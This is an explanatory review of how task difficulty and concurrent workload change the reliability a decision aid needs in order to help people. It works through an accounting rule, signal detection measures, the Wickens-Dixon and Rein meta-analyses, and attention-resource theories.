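# How task difficulty and workload change the reliability a decision aid needs to be useful

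## What break-even reliability is and what could move it

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a diagnosis, alert or recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Examples include cockpit collision warnings and programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors. Most decision aids are wrong some of the time. If someone who is right in 93% of cases working alone always adopts the answer of an aid that is right in 70%, their accuracy falls to 70%. Someone who is right in 60% of cases alone would gain ten percentage points by doing the same.

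The 70% is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right. The 93% and the 60% are unaided baselines, meaning performance on the same task, at the same difficulty and workload, without the aid. Break-even reliability is the reliability at which people perform equally well with and without the aid under the same conditions. For someone who always follows the aid, it equals their own unaided accuracy. But few people always follow it, and consulting it takes time and attention, so break-even reliability can differ noticeably from unaided accuracy. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, call it the crossover point. An earlier review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put it at about 0.70.

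A break-even estimate can be no more accurate than its baseline, which is how well people perform without the aid. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that 233 people who checked facts with an AI that was right 70% of the time were themselves right 66% of the time. Comparing those two figures doesn't show whether the AI helped, because people might have scored 55% or 75% without it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people with their own baseline on trials where the AI's advice was misleading. Accuracy in an art task was 0.512 without the advice and 0.340 with it. A break-even estimate would also need trials with good advice, in the proportion in which the aid supplies it. Rein and colleagues dropped several studies that Wickens and Dixon had used, because the no-aid conditions were not comparable enough with the aided ones.

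### Difficulty, workload and the two kinds of experiment

Task difficulty is how hard the aided judgement itself is, as measured by unaided performance. Concurrent workload is the demand that other tasks place on the person at the same time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports an experiment that involved both. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. An aircraft due to pass at three or four miles is hard to judge because it is close to the boundary. An unstable cursor takes attention away from that judgement without making the judgement itself harder. The paper uses "difficult" or "difficulty" for both task difficulty and workload.

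Studies often blur task difficulty and workload. *Automation, task difficulty, and aircrew performance* has difficulty in its title, but in its experiment two-person crews flew an emergency scenario under low and high workload. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) discuss earlier work on cognitive load and time pressure as task difficulty, although their own experiments vary only how hard the judgement is. The distinction matters because a harder judgement lowers the score that the aid has to beat, whereas a second task may lower that score and also gives the aid another place to help or harm performance. A heavier load doesn't always lower the score, because people can keep their performance steady by trying harder or changing strategy (*Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*).

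In a single-task experiment, the aided judgement is the only task people do. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses, with some shapes near the category boundary and some far from it. In the first experiment, they did this in separate sessions with an 82%-reliable aid, a 50%-reliable aid and no aid.

In a dual-task experiment, people do the aided task and a second task at the same time, and the experimenter scores both. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to judge whether the gauge reading was outside a safe range that changed on every trial. One group had no aid, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were right on 60% of trials. The unaided group also did the tracking task, so its score is a proper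 baseline for work under load. But every group had the same second task, so this experiment alone cannot show whether break-even reliability changes with workload, which would require comparing aided and unaided people at two or more levels of load.

Researchers add a second task either to load people until the main task suffers or to measure how much capacity the main task leaves over (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021, *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*). Studies of decision aids need both, since the second task keeps people busy and its score shows how the aid affected the rest of their work.

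### Reliability and sensitivity

Reliability in percent correct mixes two properties of a detector, which signal detection theory separates. Each case gives the person or the aid some amount of evidence that a signal is present, such as a weapon in a bag. Cases with a signal tend to give more evidence than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The detector answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. A low cutoff means a leaning towards yes, with more false alarms, and a high one means more misses. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two ranges lie, in standard deviations. In practice researchers compute it as

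$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, built an aid with a d′ of 3 and a neutral cutoff, which made it right 93% of the time. With the same neutral cutoff, 70% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05 and 60% to about 0.5. The two people at the start therefore differ in sensitivity by a factor of about six.

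*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives the example of an alarm that is presented with 40 signals and 60 non-signals. It sounds for 32 of the signals and 24 of the non-signals, so it is right in 32 + 36 = 68 cases out of 100. Its d′ is about 1.1, and its cutoff is biased towards sounding. Moving the cutoff to neutral raises reliability to about 71% without making the alarm any better at distinguishing signals from non-signals.

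When signals are rare, percent correct can mislead much more than that. Rein and colleagues list one aid that was right 95% of the time but caught only 40% of the signals. Two aids with the same reliability can also give quite different help. One of Dixon and colleagues' two 60% aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms in 40 trials without a failure. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. A break-even point in percent correct therefore holds for a particular cutoff and frequency of signals.

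### An accounting rule

Some arithmetic helps distinguish the ways break-even reliability could move. The following rule is a simple illustration, not a published model.

Suppose a person is right in a share $h$ of cases alone, and now has an aid of reliability $r$. In a share $p$ of cases the person defers, which means giving the aid's answer whatever their own would have been, and is right in $r$ of those. In the other $1 - p$ they answer for themselves and are right in $h$. Their accuracy is $pr + (1 - p)h$, which is $p(r - h)$ more than $h$. Now subtract $c$, the accuracy they lose by attending to the aid, and add $g$, whatever they gain on other tasks because the aid has freed some attention, in the same units:

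$$\text{Benefit} = p(r - h) - c + g$$

Set the benefit to zero, solve for $r$, and the result is the break-even reliability:

$$r^* = h + \frac{c - g}{p}$$

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a short probability analysis from the era of expert systems, is the closest published work. In its example, the user is right 60% of the time alone, has an aid that is right 70% of the time, and accepts its advice in half of all cases. In the other half, considering the advice before rejecting it leaves less time for the problem, and the user is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, worse than with no aid. In the rule's terms, losing 20 points on half the cases makes $c$ equal to 0.10, so break-even reliability is 0.60 + 0.10/0.5 = 0.80, ten points higher than the aid's.

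The table applies the rule to the two people from the opening example. The last two rows use Lehner and colleagues' attention cost, and the last one also adds an invented 8-point gain on a second task.

| User | h | p | c | g | Break-even | Benefit of a 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 93% | −11.5 points |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 60% | +5 points |
| Weak, defers more | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60% | +9 points |
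| Weak, advice costs attention | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 80% | −5 points |
| Weak, with a gain elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 64% | +3 points |

Break-even reliability can also be above 100%. If the strong user defers half the time and loses five points to the distraction, $r^*$ is 1.03, and even a perfect aid would do slight harm.

The term $g$ is awkward because tracking error and detection accuracy are measured in different units, so someone has to choose how to weigh one against the other. Dixon and colleagues told their students to give the two tasks equal priority, while Wickens and Colcombe told their pilots to put slightly more weight on tracking. The same behaviour could give a different break-even point under each weighting.

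### A steeper line or a moved crossing

Under the rule, benefit is a linear function of reliability with slope $p$. The slope reflects dependence, meaning how far a person's responses follow the aid, whether or not the person trusts it. Schuler divides dependence into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. The more a person defers to the aid, the more the benefit changes with each point of reliability gained or lost.

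The point where the line crosses zero depends on $h$, $c$ and $g$. If $c$ and $g$ cancel out, $p$ does not affect it, as the second and third rows of the table show. Otherwise, $p$ changes the distance between break-even and $h$, because someone who uses the advice more often has more chances to make up a fixed loss. In Lehner and colleagues' example, the loss shrinks as the user accepts more advice, because only rejected advice causes it. A user who accepted 80% of the advice would lose 4 points instead of 10 and would break even at 65%.

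Workload can change how much benefit added reliability brings without changing break-even reliability, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a 60% reliable aid brings no benefit under either light or heavy workload, while an 80% reliable aid brings a benefit of 6 points under light workload and 12 under heavy workload. The added reliability helps twice as much under heavy workload, and a statistical test might well detect an interaction between reliability and workload, but break-even is 60% in both conditions. To find a shift in break-even, an experiment needs an unaided baseline in each condition, and preferably aids with reliabilities above and below break-even.

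### When people defer

The rule assumes that deferral is unrelated to whether the user's own answer or the aid's is right. Deferring changes an answer only when the two disagree. Suppose the 60% user and the 70% aid make their errors independently. In 100 cases, only the aid is right in 28 and only the user is right in 18. Deferring on a random half of these gains 14 cases and loses 9, for the net gain of five points in the table. A user who could always tell which of the two was right would gain all 28 and reach 88%, while one who always chose wrongly would end at 42%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar range. If an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

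The rule therefore depends heavily on this assumption. Lehner and colleagues defend it as the default, arguing that a weaker problem-solver who has not yet worked on the problem is unlikely to be good at spotting a stronger one's mistakes. But if their user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises from 55% to 66%, and a user who weighed every piece of advice by its quality could do even better. Bartlett and McCarley test two published models with blind deferral of the kind the rule assumes. In one, a coin flip settles each disagreement, and in the other, the person defers with a probability equal to the aid's reliability.

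Some recent data suggest that blind deferral is a fair approximation. In the art task of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 31% of the cases where switching would have corrected them, and in about 33% of the cases where it would have made them wrong. For a dermatology task, the figures were 10% and 15%. These participants were, if anything, slightly worse than random at choosing when to defer. These are only two tasks, though, and people may choose better on others.

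Measuring $p$ by simple agreement with the aid overstates it, because people often agree with an aid they have ignored. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises agreement scores on similar grounds. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then separate the loss caused by deferring too often or too rarely from the loss caused by deferring in the wrong cases. The accounting rule includes how often people defer but not how well they choose when to defer, so it will overestimate break-even reliability for a user with good judgement about the aid.

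### What difficulty and workload could change

A harder judgement lowers $h$, and if nothing else changes, break-even falls by the same amount. But cases that are hard for people may also be hard for the aid. If a user's accuracy drops from 80% to 65% on hard cases while the aid's drops from 85% to 60%, the aid goes from useful to harmful even though break-even has fallen.

The effect of workload is less predictable because it can change every term. A busy person may judge worse, which lowers $h$ and break-even with it. They may also benefit more from any attention the aid frees, which raises $g$ and lowers break-even further. But reading and checking the advice may hurt their performance more than it would if they had time to spare, which raises break-even. Suppose a second task cuts unaided accuracy from 80% to 70%, and the person defers in half of all cases. An extra five-point loss from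 reading and checking the advice is then enough to return break-even to 80%.

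## The view that one break-even point near 70% holds across tasks

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), the human-factors researchers Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and put the break-even point at a reliability of 0.70. Later researchers treat the figure as a benchmark. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of people looking for faults with the help of an AI, cites it as the level below which people tend to do worse with an aid than without one. Still, a single break-even point for every task looks unlikely, because so many of the factors that determine it can vary.

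### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 0.70

Wickens and Dixon drew 35 data points from 20 studies, according to their abstract, though Rein and colleagues, who later reworked the material for the FAA, count 16. Each data point compares people who had an imperfect aid with people who did the same task unaided. Studies had to include a no-aid condition and at least one aid that was sometimes wrong, and report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Users had to be able to see all the raw information that the aid had. They also had to know that the aid made mistakes, either because the experimenters had told them or because they had seen some in training. Otherwise, some of the harm might have come from people expecting a perfect aid.

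Wickens and Dixon then scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80% aid than with none, and worse still with a 60% aid, the 80% aid scored −1 and the 60% aid −2.

A straight line fitted to the 35 scores rose strongly with reliability and crossed zero at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

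This argument for a general figure has merit. Wickens and Dixon compared every aid with unaided people doing the same task, so they didn't mistake an easy task for a good aid. The relation between an aid's reliability and its benefit appeared across studies from different settings, including cars and cockpits. Designers also often have to choose an aid before anyone has measured how well its users do without it, and even a rough average helps them choose.

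The FAA needed such a figure for Conflict Probe, a program that predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other. It wanted to know whether the program was accurate enough to put in front of the controller who works the radar screen. Rein and colleagues kept Wickens and Dixon's four conditions but changed much of the rest. They used only nine of the earlier studies and added three, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies. In place of the scores they used Cohen's d, the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Their line was

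$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. It predicts a large benefit from an 80% aid (d of about 1.0) and a smaller loss from a 60% aid (about −0.4). They published a conference version as *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance* (2013). Two different methods, applied to overlapping but different sets of studies, had put the crossing within five points of each other.

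The change of measure was worthwhile because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so a score based on it can rank aids in the wrong order. In Rein and colleagues' list, an aid for spotting aircraft conflicts had an effect of 1.06 that was not significant, while an aid in a detection task had a significant effect of 0.43. The earlier scheme would give the first aid a score of 0 and the second a score of at least 1.

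### Why workload might steepen the line and leave the crossing alone

Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more when workload was high. Their explanation was that people with several things to do depend on the aid to free their attention for other tasks, and keep depending on it even when it is bad. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a more recent paper on how people comply with automation, credits them with comparing this to someone in the water holding on to a concrete life preserver.

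Under this explanation, higher workload raises $p$, the share of cases in which the user defers, in the accounting rule. That makes the line steeper without necessarily moving the break-even point, so Wickens and Dixon could report both a strong effect of workload and a single break-even point without contradiction. But their explanation doesn't guarantee a single break-even point, since workload may also change unaided accuracy and how much attending to the aid hurts performance.

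There is good evidence that people with several tasks check automation less. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed low, stayed high, or switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

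A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to manual tasks competing with the automated one for attention. This fits Wickens and Dixon's account of $p$ but tells us less about break-even, because catching the aid's failures is only part of performance, and a person who stops checking has more time for other tasks. The 1993 experiment is also among those that Rein and colleagues dropped for lack of a comparable no-aid condition.

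The other half of the explanation is that people keep relying on an aid even when it is poor. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75% correct, or a d′ of 1.35, and write that below it people may continue to depend on an aid they would do better to ignore. In support, they cite Wickens and Dixon's synthesis and Maltz and Shinar's *New Alternative Methods of Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition* (2003), a study of people searching for targets with imperfect cues. But they also cite Maltz and Shinar for nearly the opposite claim, that people given many false alarms may start to ignore the aid. Both can be true, since an aid can be poor because it misses targets or because it raises false alarms, and only false alarms give people an obvious reason to ignore it.

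Maltz and Shinar's study is weaker evidence about the threshold itself because they compared unaided people with the average of several aided groups whose cues differed in reliability. Rein and colleagues excluded the study because nobody can tell from such an average which cues, if any, left people worse off than having none.

People also stop relying on bad aids more readily than the life preserver image suggests. Schuler pooled studies of responses to alarms and found that people complied blindly less often when a smaller share of the alarms was genuine (a regression coefficient of 0.74). They also relied blindly on silence less often when it was less trustworthy (0.89). As the aid got worse, they more often checked its answer against other information.

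If people rely less on less reliable aids, benefit follows a curve as reliability changes. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone might defer to a 90% aid in 90% of cases and to a 50% aid in 50% of cases. They would gain 18 percentage points in accuracy from the first and lose only 10 from the second. A straight line fitted to such data would cross zero somewhat below the true break-even point. Extra checking also takes attention, which raises $c$ for the worst aids and shifts that crossing upward.

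### How well the data fix the crossing

Rein and colleagues tested their break-even estimate by drawing 34 comparisons at random from their list, with repeats allowed, and fitting a new line. They did this a million times. In 95% of the draws, the break-even point fell between 0.39 and 0.72, so an aid that is right half the time could be above or below it. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped. Without two exceptionally large effects from one visual search experiment, it explained 13%, and the break-even point moved to 0.62. Individual comparisons scatter around the original line with a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is as much as the line rises when reliability increases by 22 percentage points.

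Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the comparisons were independent, although six of them come from a single study. All nine negative effects in the list come from just two of the 12 studies. If Rein and colleagues had drawn random samples of whole studies, about one sample in nine would have contained neither of the two, and so no negative effects from which to locate a crossing. They also note that without those two studies, which came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, there is no crossing to interpolate. One of the two is Dixon and colleagues' experiment with the tracking task and the hard-to-read gauge.

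Wickens and Dixon's narrower confidence interval, 0.63 to 0.77, has a related problem. By Rein and colleagues' count, the aid significantly worsened performance in only five of their 16 studies. The interval also estimates where the average line reaches break-even, which doesn't show that most tasks break even within that range.

### Single-task and multi-task studies

Rein and colleagues record whether each of their 34 comparisons comes from a single-task or a multi-task experiment, but they fit one line to all of them. Their list is detailed enough to fit a separate line to each type. All 19 single-task effects are positive, including two effects of about 3 for an aid that was only 67% reliable. The nine negative effects are all among the 15 from multi-task experiments.

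A line through the multi-task comparisons alone has a slope of about 5.2 and crosses zero at about 77% reliability. The single-task line has a slope of only 1.3 and stays above zero at every possible reliability. The pooled line is steeper than both, with a slope of 7.1, partly because the single-task experiments happened to have more reliable aids (84% on average, against 68%) as well as better results. Much of the apparent effect of reliability is therefore a difference between the two groups of experiments.

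The steeper multi-task line agrees with Wickens and Dixon's finding about workload. However, the two lines have different break-even points, which is inconsistent with a single figure for all tasks. This is only weak evidence that an aid must be more reliable when the user has other work, because the negative multi-task effects come from two similar studies, and the other six multi-task comparisons are all zero or positive, at reliabilities from 60% to 88%. The single-task experiments also used different tasks and different people, so workload is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

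In 12 of the 15 multi-task comparisons, the score is for a task that people treated as less important than something else they were doing. If the aid freed attention for the main task, these scores omit the resulting gain, which is part of $g$, and so may make the break-even point look too high.

Comparing aids within a study avoids most of these problems, since the task and the people are at least similar. Six of the 12 studies tested two imperfect aids of different reliability. The table gives the average effect of each aid in Rein and colleagues' list, and the reliability at which a straight line through the two averages would reach zero effect.

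| Aided task | Other tasks too? | Reliabilities | Average effects (d) | Crossing if extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | No | 71%, 96% | 1.07, 1.69 | 28% |
| Combat identification | No | 75%, 88% | 0.75, 1.59 | 63% |
| Air traffic control | Yes | 67%, 75% | 0.07, 0.49 | 66% |
| Visual search | No | 75%, 95% | 1.43, 6.12 | 69% |
| Controlling unmanned aircraft | Yes | 64%, 80% | −0.58, −0.18 | 87% |
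| Watching for rare signals | No | 95%, 98% | 0.47, 0.81 | 91% |

In all six studies, people did better with the more reliable aid, which is good evidence that reliability matters. Three of the estimated break-even points fall between 63% and 69%, which gives reasonable support to a single figure near 70%, but the other three are far outside that range. All six estimates are very rough, because each rests on two averages and in some studies the aids differed in more than reliability. For example, the 71% reliable driving aid caught every danger but gave false alarms in 47% of safe cases, while the 96% reliable aid gave no false alarms but missed 11% of dangers.

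Every crossing in the table also lies outside the range that the experimenters tested. None of the six studies found that one aid did harm on average and a better one helped. The 0.65 figure instead comes from comparing studies in which aids did harm with other studies in which they helped.

### Averaging over different baselines

Comparing each aid with its own no-aid condition gives a fair measure of benefit on the vertical axis, but the horizontal axis still shows reliability without adjusting for how accurate people were unaided. Suppose that without an aid, people are right 60% of the time on one task and 80% on another. With an aid, they defer to it in half of all cases on both tasks, and attending to it does not hurt their performance.

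| Reliability of the aid | Benefit, 60% baseline | Benefit, 80% baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 70% | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 80% | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| 90% | +15 | +5 | +10 |

The averages form a straight line that crosses zero at 70%, although neither task breaks even there. A 70% aid helps one group by five points and harms the other by five. If there were three tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, the line would cross zero at 65%. If experimenters tend to choose tasks that people can do moderately well, to leave room for an aid to help or harm, we would expect a pooled crossing around 70% even without a general law.

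One figure could hold on each task only if the other terms of the rule cancelled out the differences in baseline. At the same rate of deferral, people with the 60% baseline would need to lose a net five points from attending to the aid, and people with the 80% baseline would need to gain five. The argument for a general figure includes no reason to expect this.

Differences in skill can have the same effect as differences between tasks. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners and novices looked for threats in X-ray images, some with a diagnostic aid and some without. The screeners detected threats far better overall (an average score of 2.31 against 1.32). The aid clearly improved the novices' detection (d = 1.13) but had no significant effect on the screeners' (d = 0.14). The difference between the two groups' gains just missed significance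 (p = 0.06), so the evidence is suggestive. Rein and colleagues had the same worry about applying their figure to air traffic control, because most people in their pooled studies were not experts. They thought experienced controllers might do worse even with an aid that was right 80% or 90% of the time.

The reliability figures are also not fully comparable. For Conflict Probe, FAA engineers counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, although a conflict meant less than 5 miles and 1,000 feet. By that count, the best version of the program was right about 96% of the time in the airspace around Washington, but many of its correct answers were non-alerts for aircraft that no controller would have worried about. When Rein and colleagues gave no credit for correct non-alerts, the highest figure was 19%. The program was therefore far above or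 far below the 70% break-even point, depending on the counting method. The experiments they pooled had no common rule for counting correct non-alerts. Some reported none, and in others they made up as much as 95% of all events.

They looked for a more stable threshold in other measures and did not find one. Neither the aid's hit rate nor the share of its alarms that were genuine was reliably related to its benefit. A higher false-alarm rate went with less benefit (a correlation of −0.41), but the correlation became +0.42 when they removed four influential comparisons.

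How an aid presents its answer can matter even when its reliability stays the same. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, the AI was right 70% of the time, which matches Wickens and Dixon's 2007 crossover. A black-box version, which gave only indirect cues, left people's performance no different from working alone, as expected at that crossover. An explainable version with the same reliability worked as a direct visual cue and made people faster and more accurate than they were with the black box or alone.

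## The view that hard tasks and heavy workload lower the break-even point

If the break-even point depends on how well people do alone, the same unreliable aid could help someone who is struggling but harm someone who is coping well. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) take this view of pilots who control unmanned aircraft, expecting automation to help more when the task it might take over is harder and when the pilot has more other work to do.

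Two separate arguments support this view. The baseline argument is that difficulty and load both reduce people's unaided accuracy, $h$, so a less reliable aid can match them. The resource argument concerns $g$, the gain on other tasks. An alert saves people from constantly watching the raw data, so they can give more attention to the rest of their work. A heavy workload can support both arguments, but a hard judgement with no other tasks supports only the baseline argument, because there is no other work to improve.

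### The baseline argument

In a yes-or-no judgement where both answers are equally common, people who guess are still right half the time. A lower baseline alone therefore can't bring the break-even point below 50%, which is also the reliability of an aid that guesses.

The argument's practical importance depends on how far $h$ falls, and a demanding second task doesn't always lower it much. In Wickens and colleagues' simulation, unaided pilots detected every system failure under low workload and 92% under high workload. An aid that was right 60% of the time was unlikely to improve on that, and busy pilots with such an aid did much worse than busy pilots without one.

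### Kahneman's single capacity

The resource argument depends on a theory of why one task interferes with another. Early theories of attention assumed a bottleneck, a stage at which the mind can deal with only one stimulus or one response at a time. In *Attention and Effort*, Kahneman (1973) instead proposed that people have a limited overall capacity for mental work, which they can divide quite freely among several activities.

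In this model, a mental activity needs both information and attention, and harder activities need more attention. People direct their attention partly by intention and partly automatically, as when they look at something that suddenly moves. If an activity gets too little attention, they do it badly or fail. A driver who stops talking while turning into traffic is shifting attention from the conversation to the turn.

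The total supply of attention also varies. Kahneman compares it to a power station that burns more fuel when someone switches on a toaster. People work harder as a task becomes more demanding, but their effort rises more slowly than the demand, so they make more errors. They can't make up the difference by deciding to try harder. Kahneman suggests that people could not put as much effort into remembering four digits for ten seconds as they need to multiply 83 by 27 in their heads, even if their lives depended on it.

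Kahneman and two colleagues tested this idea by rewarding or penalising people two or ten cents a trial and measuring their pupil width as a sign of effort. The higher stakes had a marginal effect on pupil width during an easy task and none during a harder one, while task difficulty had a large effect. Kahneman describes the study as far from conclusive.

The model supports both arguments. A harder judgement widens the gap between the attention it needs and the attention it gets, which lowers $h$. A second task draws on the same supply of attention, so performance suffers on one task or both. If an aid reduces the attention that monitoring needs, more is left for the other task. Interference between tasks grows with load, so the same reduction should help a busy person more. Kahneman also expects some interference well before people reach the limit of their capacity, which implies that $g$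 grows gradually with workload.

But the model also gives a reason to expect $g$ to be smaller than the saving. If effort depends on demand, someone whose monitoring has become easier may work less hard. Most of the saved attention would go to the other task only if that task had been seriously short of attention.

*Is attention really effort?* (2018) objects that Kahneman's book *Attention and Effort* doesn't clearly define effort. This matters for decision aids because, without an independent measure of effort, a researcher could attribute any improvement on a second task to effort freed by the aid. Kahneman hoped that physiological measures such as pupil width would provide common units for different kinds of mental work.

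### When more attention cannot help

Kahneman notes that some signals are so faint that no amount of attention makes them clear. In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow developed this into a general distinction. Performance is resource-limited if more attention, memory or other mental resources would improve it, and data-limited if they would not because the information is too poor. In a passage quoted by Smith (2003) in *Course Handout*, they write that most tasks are resource-limited until the person has done all the processing possible, and data-limited after that. A graph of performance against resources therefore typically rises and then levels off.

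Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, put the idea in a formula:

$$P = f(STP, R)$$

Here $P$ is performance and $R$ is the resources the person invests. $STP$ stands for subject-task parameters, the features of the task and the person that the person can't change at the time, such as stimulus quality and prior practice. Navon and Gopher's example is someone counting the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The person can choose how hard to concentrate, but not how light it is or how good they are at telling a rooster from a hen.

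The formula helps distinguish two kinds of hard judgement. A person counting birds in a dark barnyard can't be very accurate, however hard they concentrate. In a well-lit barnyard full of moving birds, a person may be able to count accurately, but only with a lot of attention. Both people might be right 60% of the time, which gives them the same break-even reliability under the baseline argument. But freeing some of their attention could improve only the count in the crowded barnyard. In the dark one, a useful aid would be one that adds other information, such as a scanner that reads tags on the birds' legs.

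The resource argument fails when the second task can't use the attention an aid frees, because $g$ is then zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 100 units of attention and uses 40 to watch a gauge. An alert reduces this to 25, which frees 15 units. If the second task can use only 50 units, it already had enough and gains nothing. If it can use 80, it had been getting 60 and now gets 75. If each extra unit raises performance on that task by 0.2 percentage points, $g$ is 3 points.

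Navon and Gopher weigh $g$ against a change in the aided judgement using an indifference curve, a tool from economics that joins all the combinations of performance on two tasks that a person values equally. Schuler found that participants accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to a tracking task. Someone who scored only the detection task would count the lost accuracy as harm, even if the participants preferred the exchange.

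### Separate resources for seeing and hearing

If all tasks drew on one pool of attention, interference between them would depend only on how much each task needed. Kahneman acknowledges that tasks also interfere when they need the same mechanism, as when someone has to look in two places at once. Navon and Gopher propose several mechanisms, each with its own capacity. They argue that a person's capacity or mental load may then have no single measure.

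Wickens developed this into multiple-resource theory, which distinguishes mental resources along four dimensions. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes them as follows:

- Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Spatial tasks use different resources from verbal ones.
- Seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- Within vision, reading and recognising objects use different resources from sensing movement and orientation.

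Two tasks should interfere less when they use different resources. For a pilot watching a cursor, a spoken alert should therefore interfere less than a visual one. Under the accounting rule, it should have a smaller $c$ or allow a larger $g$, so it should break even at a lower reliability. The spoken alert still interferes somewhat, because seeing and hearing share some perceptual resources.

Wickens gives a simple way to estimate the difference. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair scores up to 4 more points for the resources the tasks share, so the total is between 0 and 8. Suppose tracking scores 2 and responding to an alert scores 1. If a visual alert adds 3 points for shared resources and a spoken alert adds 1, the totals are 6 and 4.

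A slightly modified version of this model did well in a driving simulator. People drove on three kinds of road while doing a second task, whose information they heard, read on a high display, or read on a low display. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98% of the variance in interference with responses to hazards and 92% of the variance in interference with the second task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected lane keeping and let the other tasks suffer. People with a decision aid may likewise protect their most important task, in which case any gain from the aid would appear mainly in their other tasks.

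According to the rival theory of auditory preemption, a sound such as a spoken alert pulls attention away from whatever the person is doing, so it helps with the alerted task and disrupts the ongoing one. Wickens and Colcombe compared the two theories in their cockpit experiments. In the first experiment, pilots responded equally fast to spoken and visual alerts. Across both experiments, they found some evidence of preemption as false alarms became more frequent, so the advantage of a spoken alert may shrink if many alerts are false.

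Multiple-resource theory is less useful for explaining hard judgements that people make with nothing else to do. Wickens writes that the distinction between resources matters mainly when several tasks together overload someone, and has little relevance to the demands of a single task or to people with capacity to spare. The model is also meant to compare conditions and can't predict how well people will perform in any one condition. Designers could use it to choose between a spoken and a visual alert, but not to calculate how reliable either one must be.

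### The same aid in three situations

The table shows how the two arguments combine. In every row, the aid is right 70% of the time, the person defers to it in 30% of cases ($p$ = 0.3), and attending to it lowers accuracy by one percentage point ($c$ = 0.01). All the figures are invented.

| Situation | h | g | Break-even | Benefit of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy judgement, no other task | 0.93 | 0 | 96% | −7.9 points |
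| Hard judgement, no other task | 0.60 | 0 | 63% | +2 points |
| Easy judgement under load | 0.75 | 0.03 | 68% | +0.5 points |

An aid that lowers performance by about eight points for a user with an easy judgement and a light workload slightly helps someone with a harder judgement or more work. For the hard judgement, the whole difference comes from the lower baseline. For the easy judgement under load, the lower baseline reduces the break-even point from 96% to 78%, which is still above the aid's reliability. The three-point gain on the other task reduces it by another ten points, to 68%.

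Because the rule divides $g$ by $p$, a gain of three points moves break-even by ten. This makes the result under load fragile. If a busy person loses two points instead of one by attending to the aid, the half-point benefit becomes a half-point loss.

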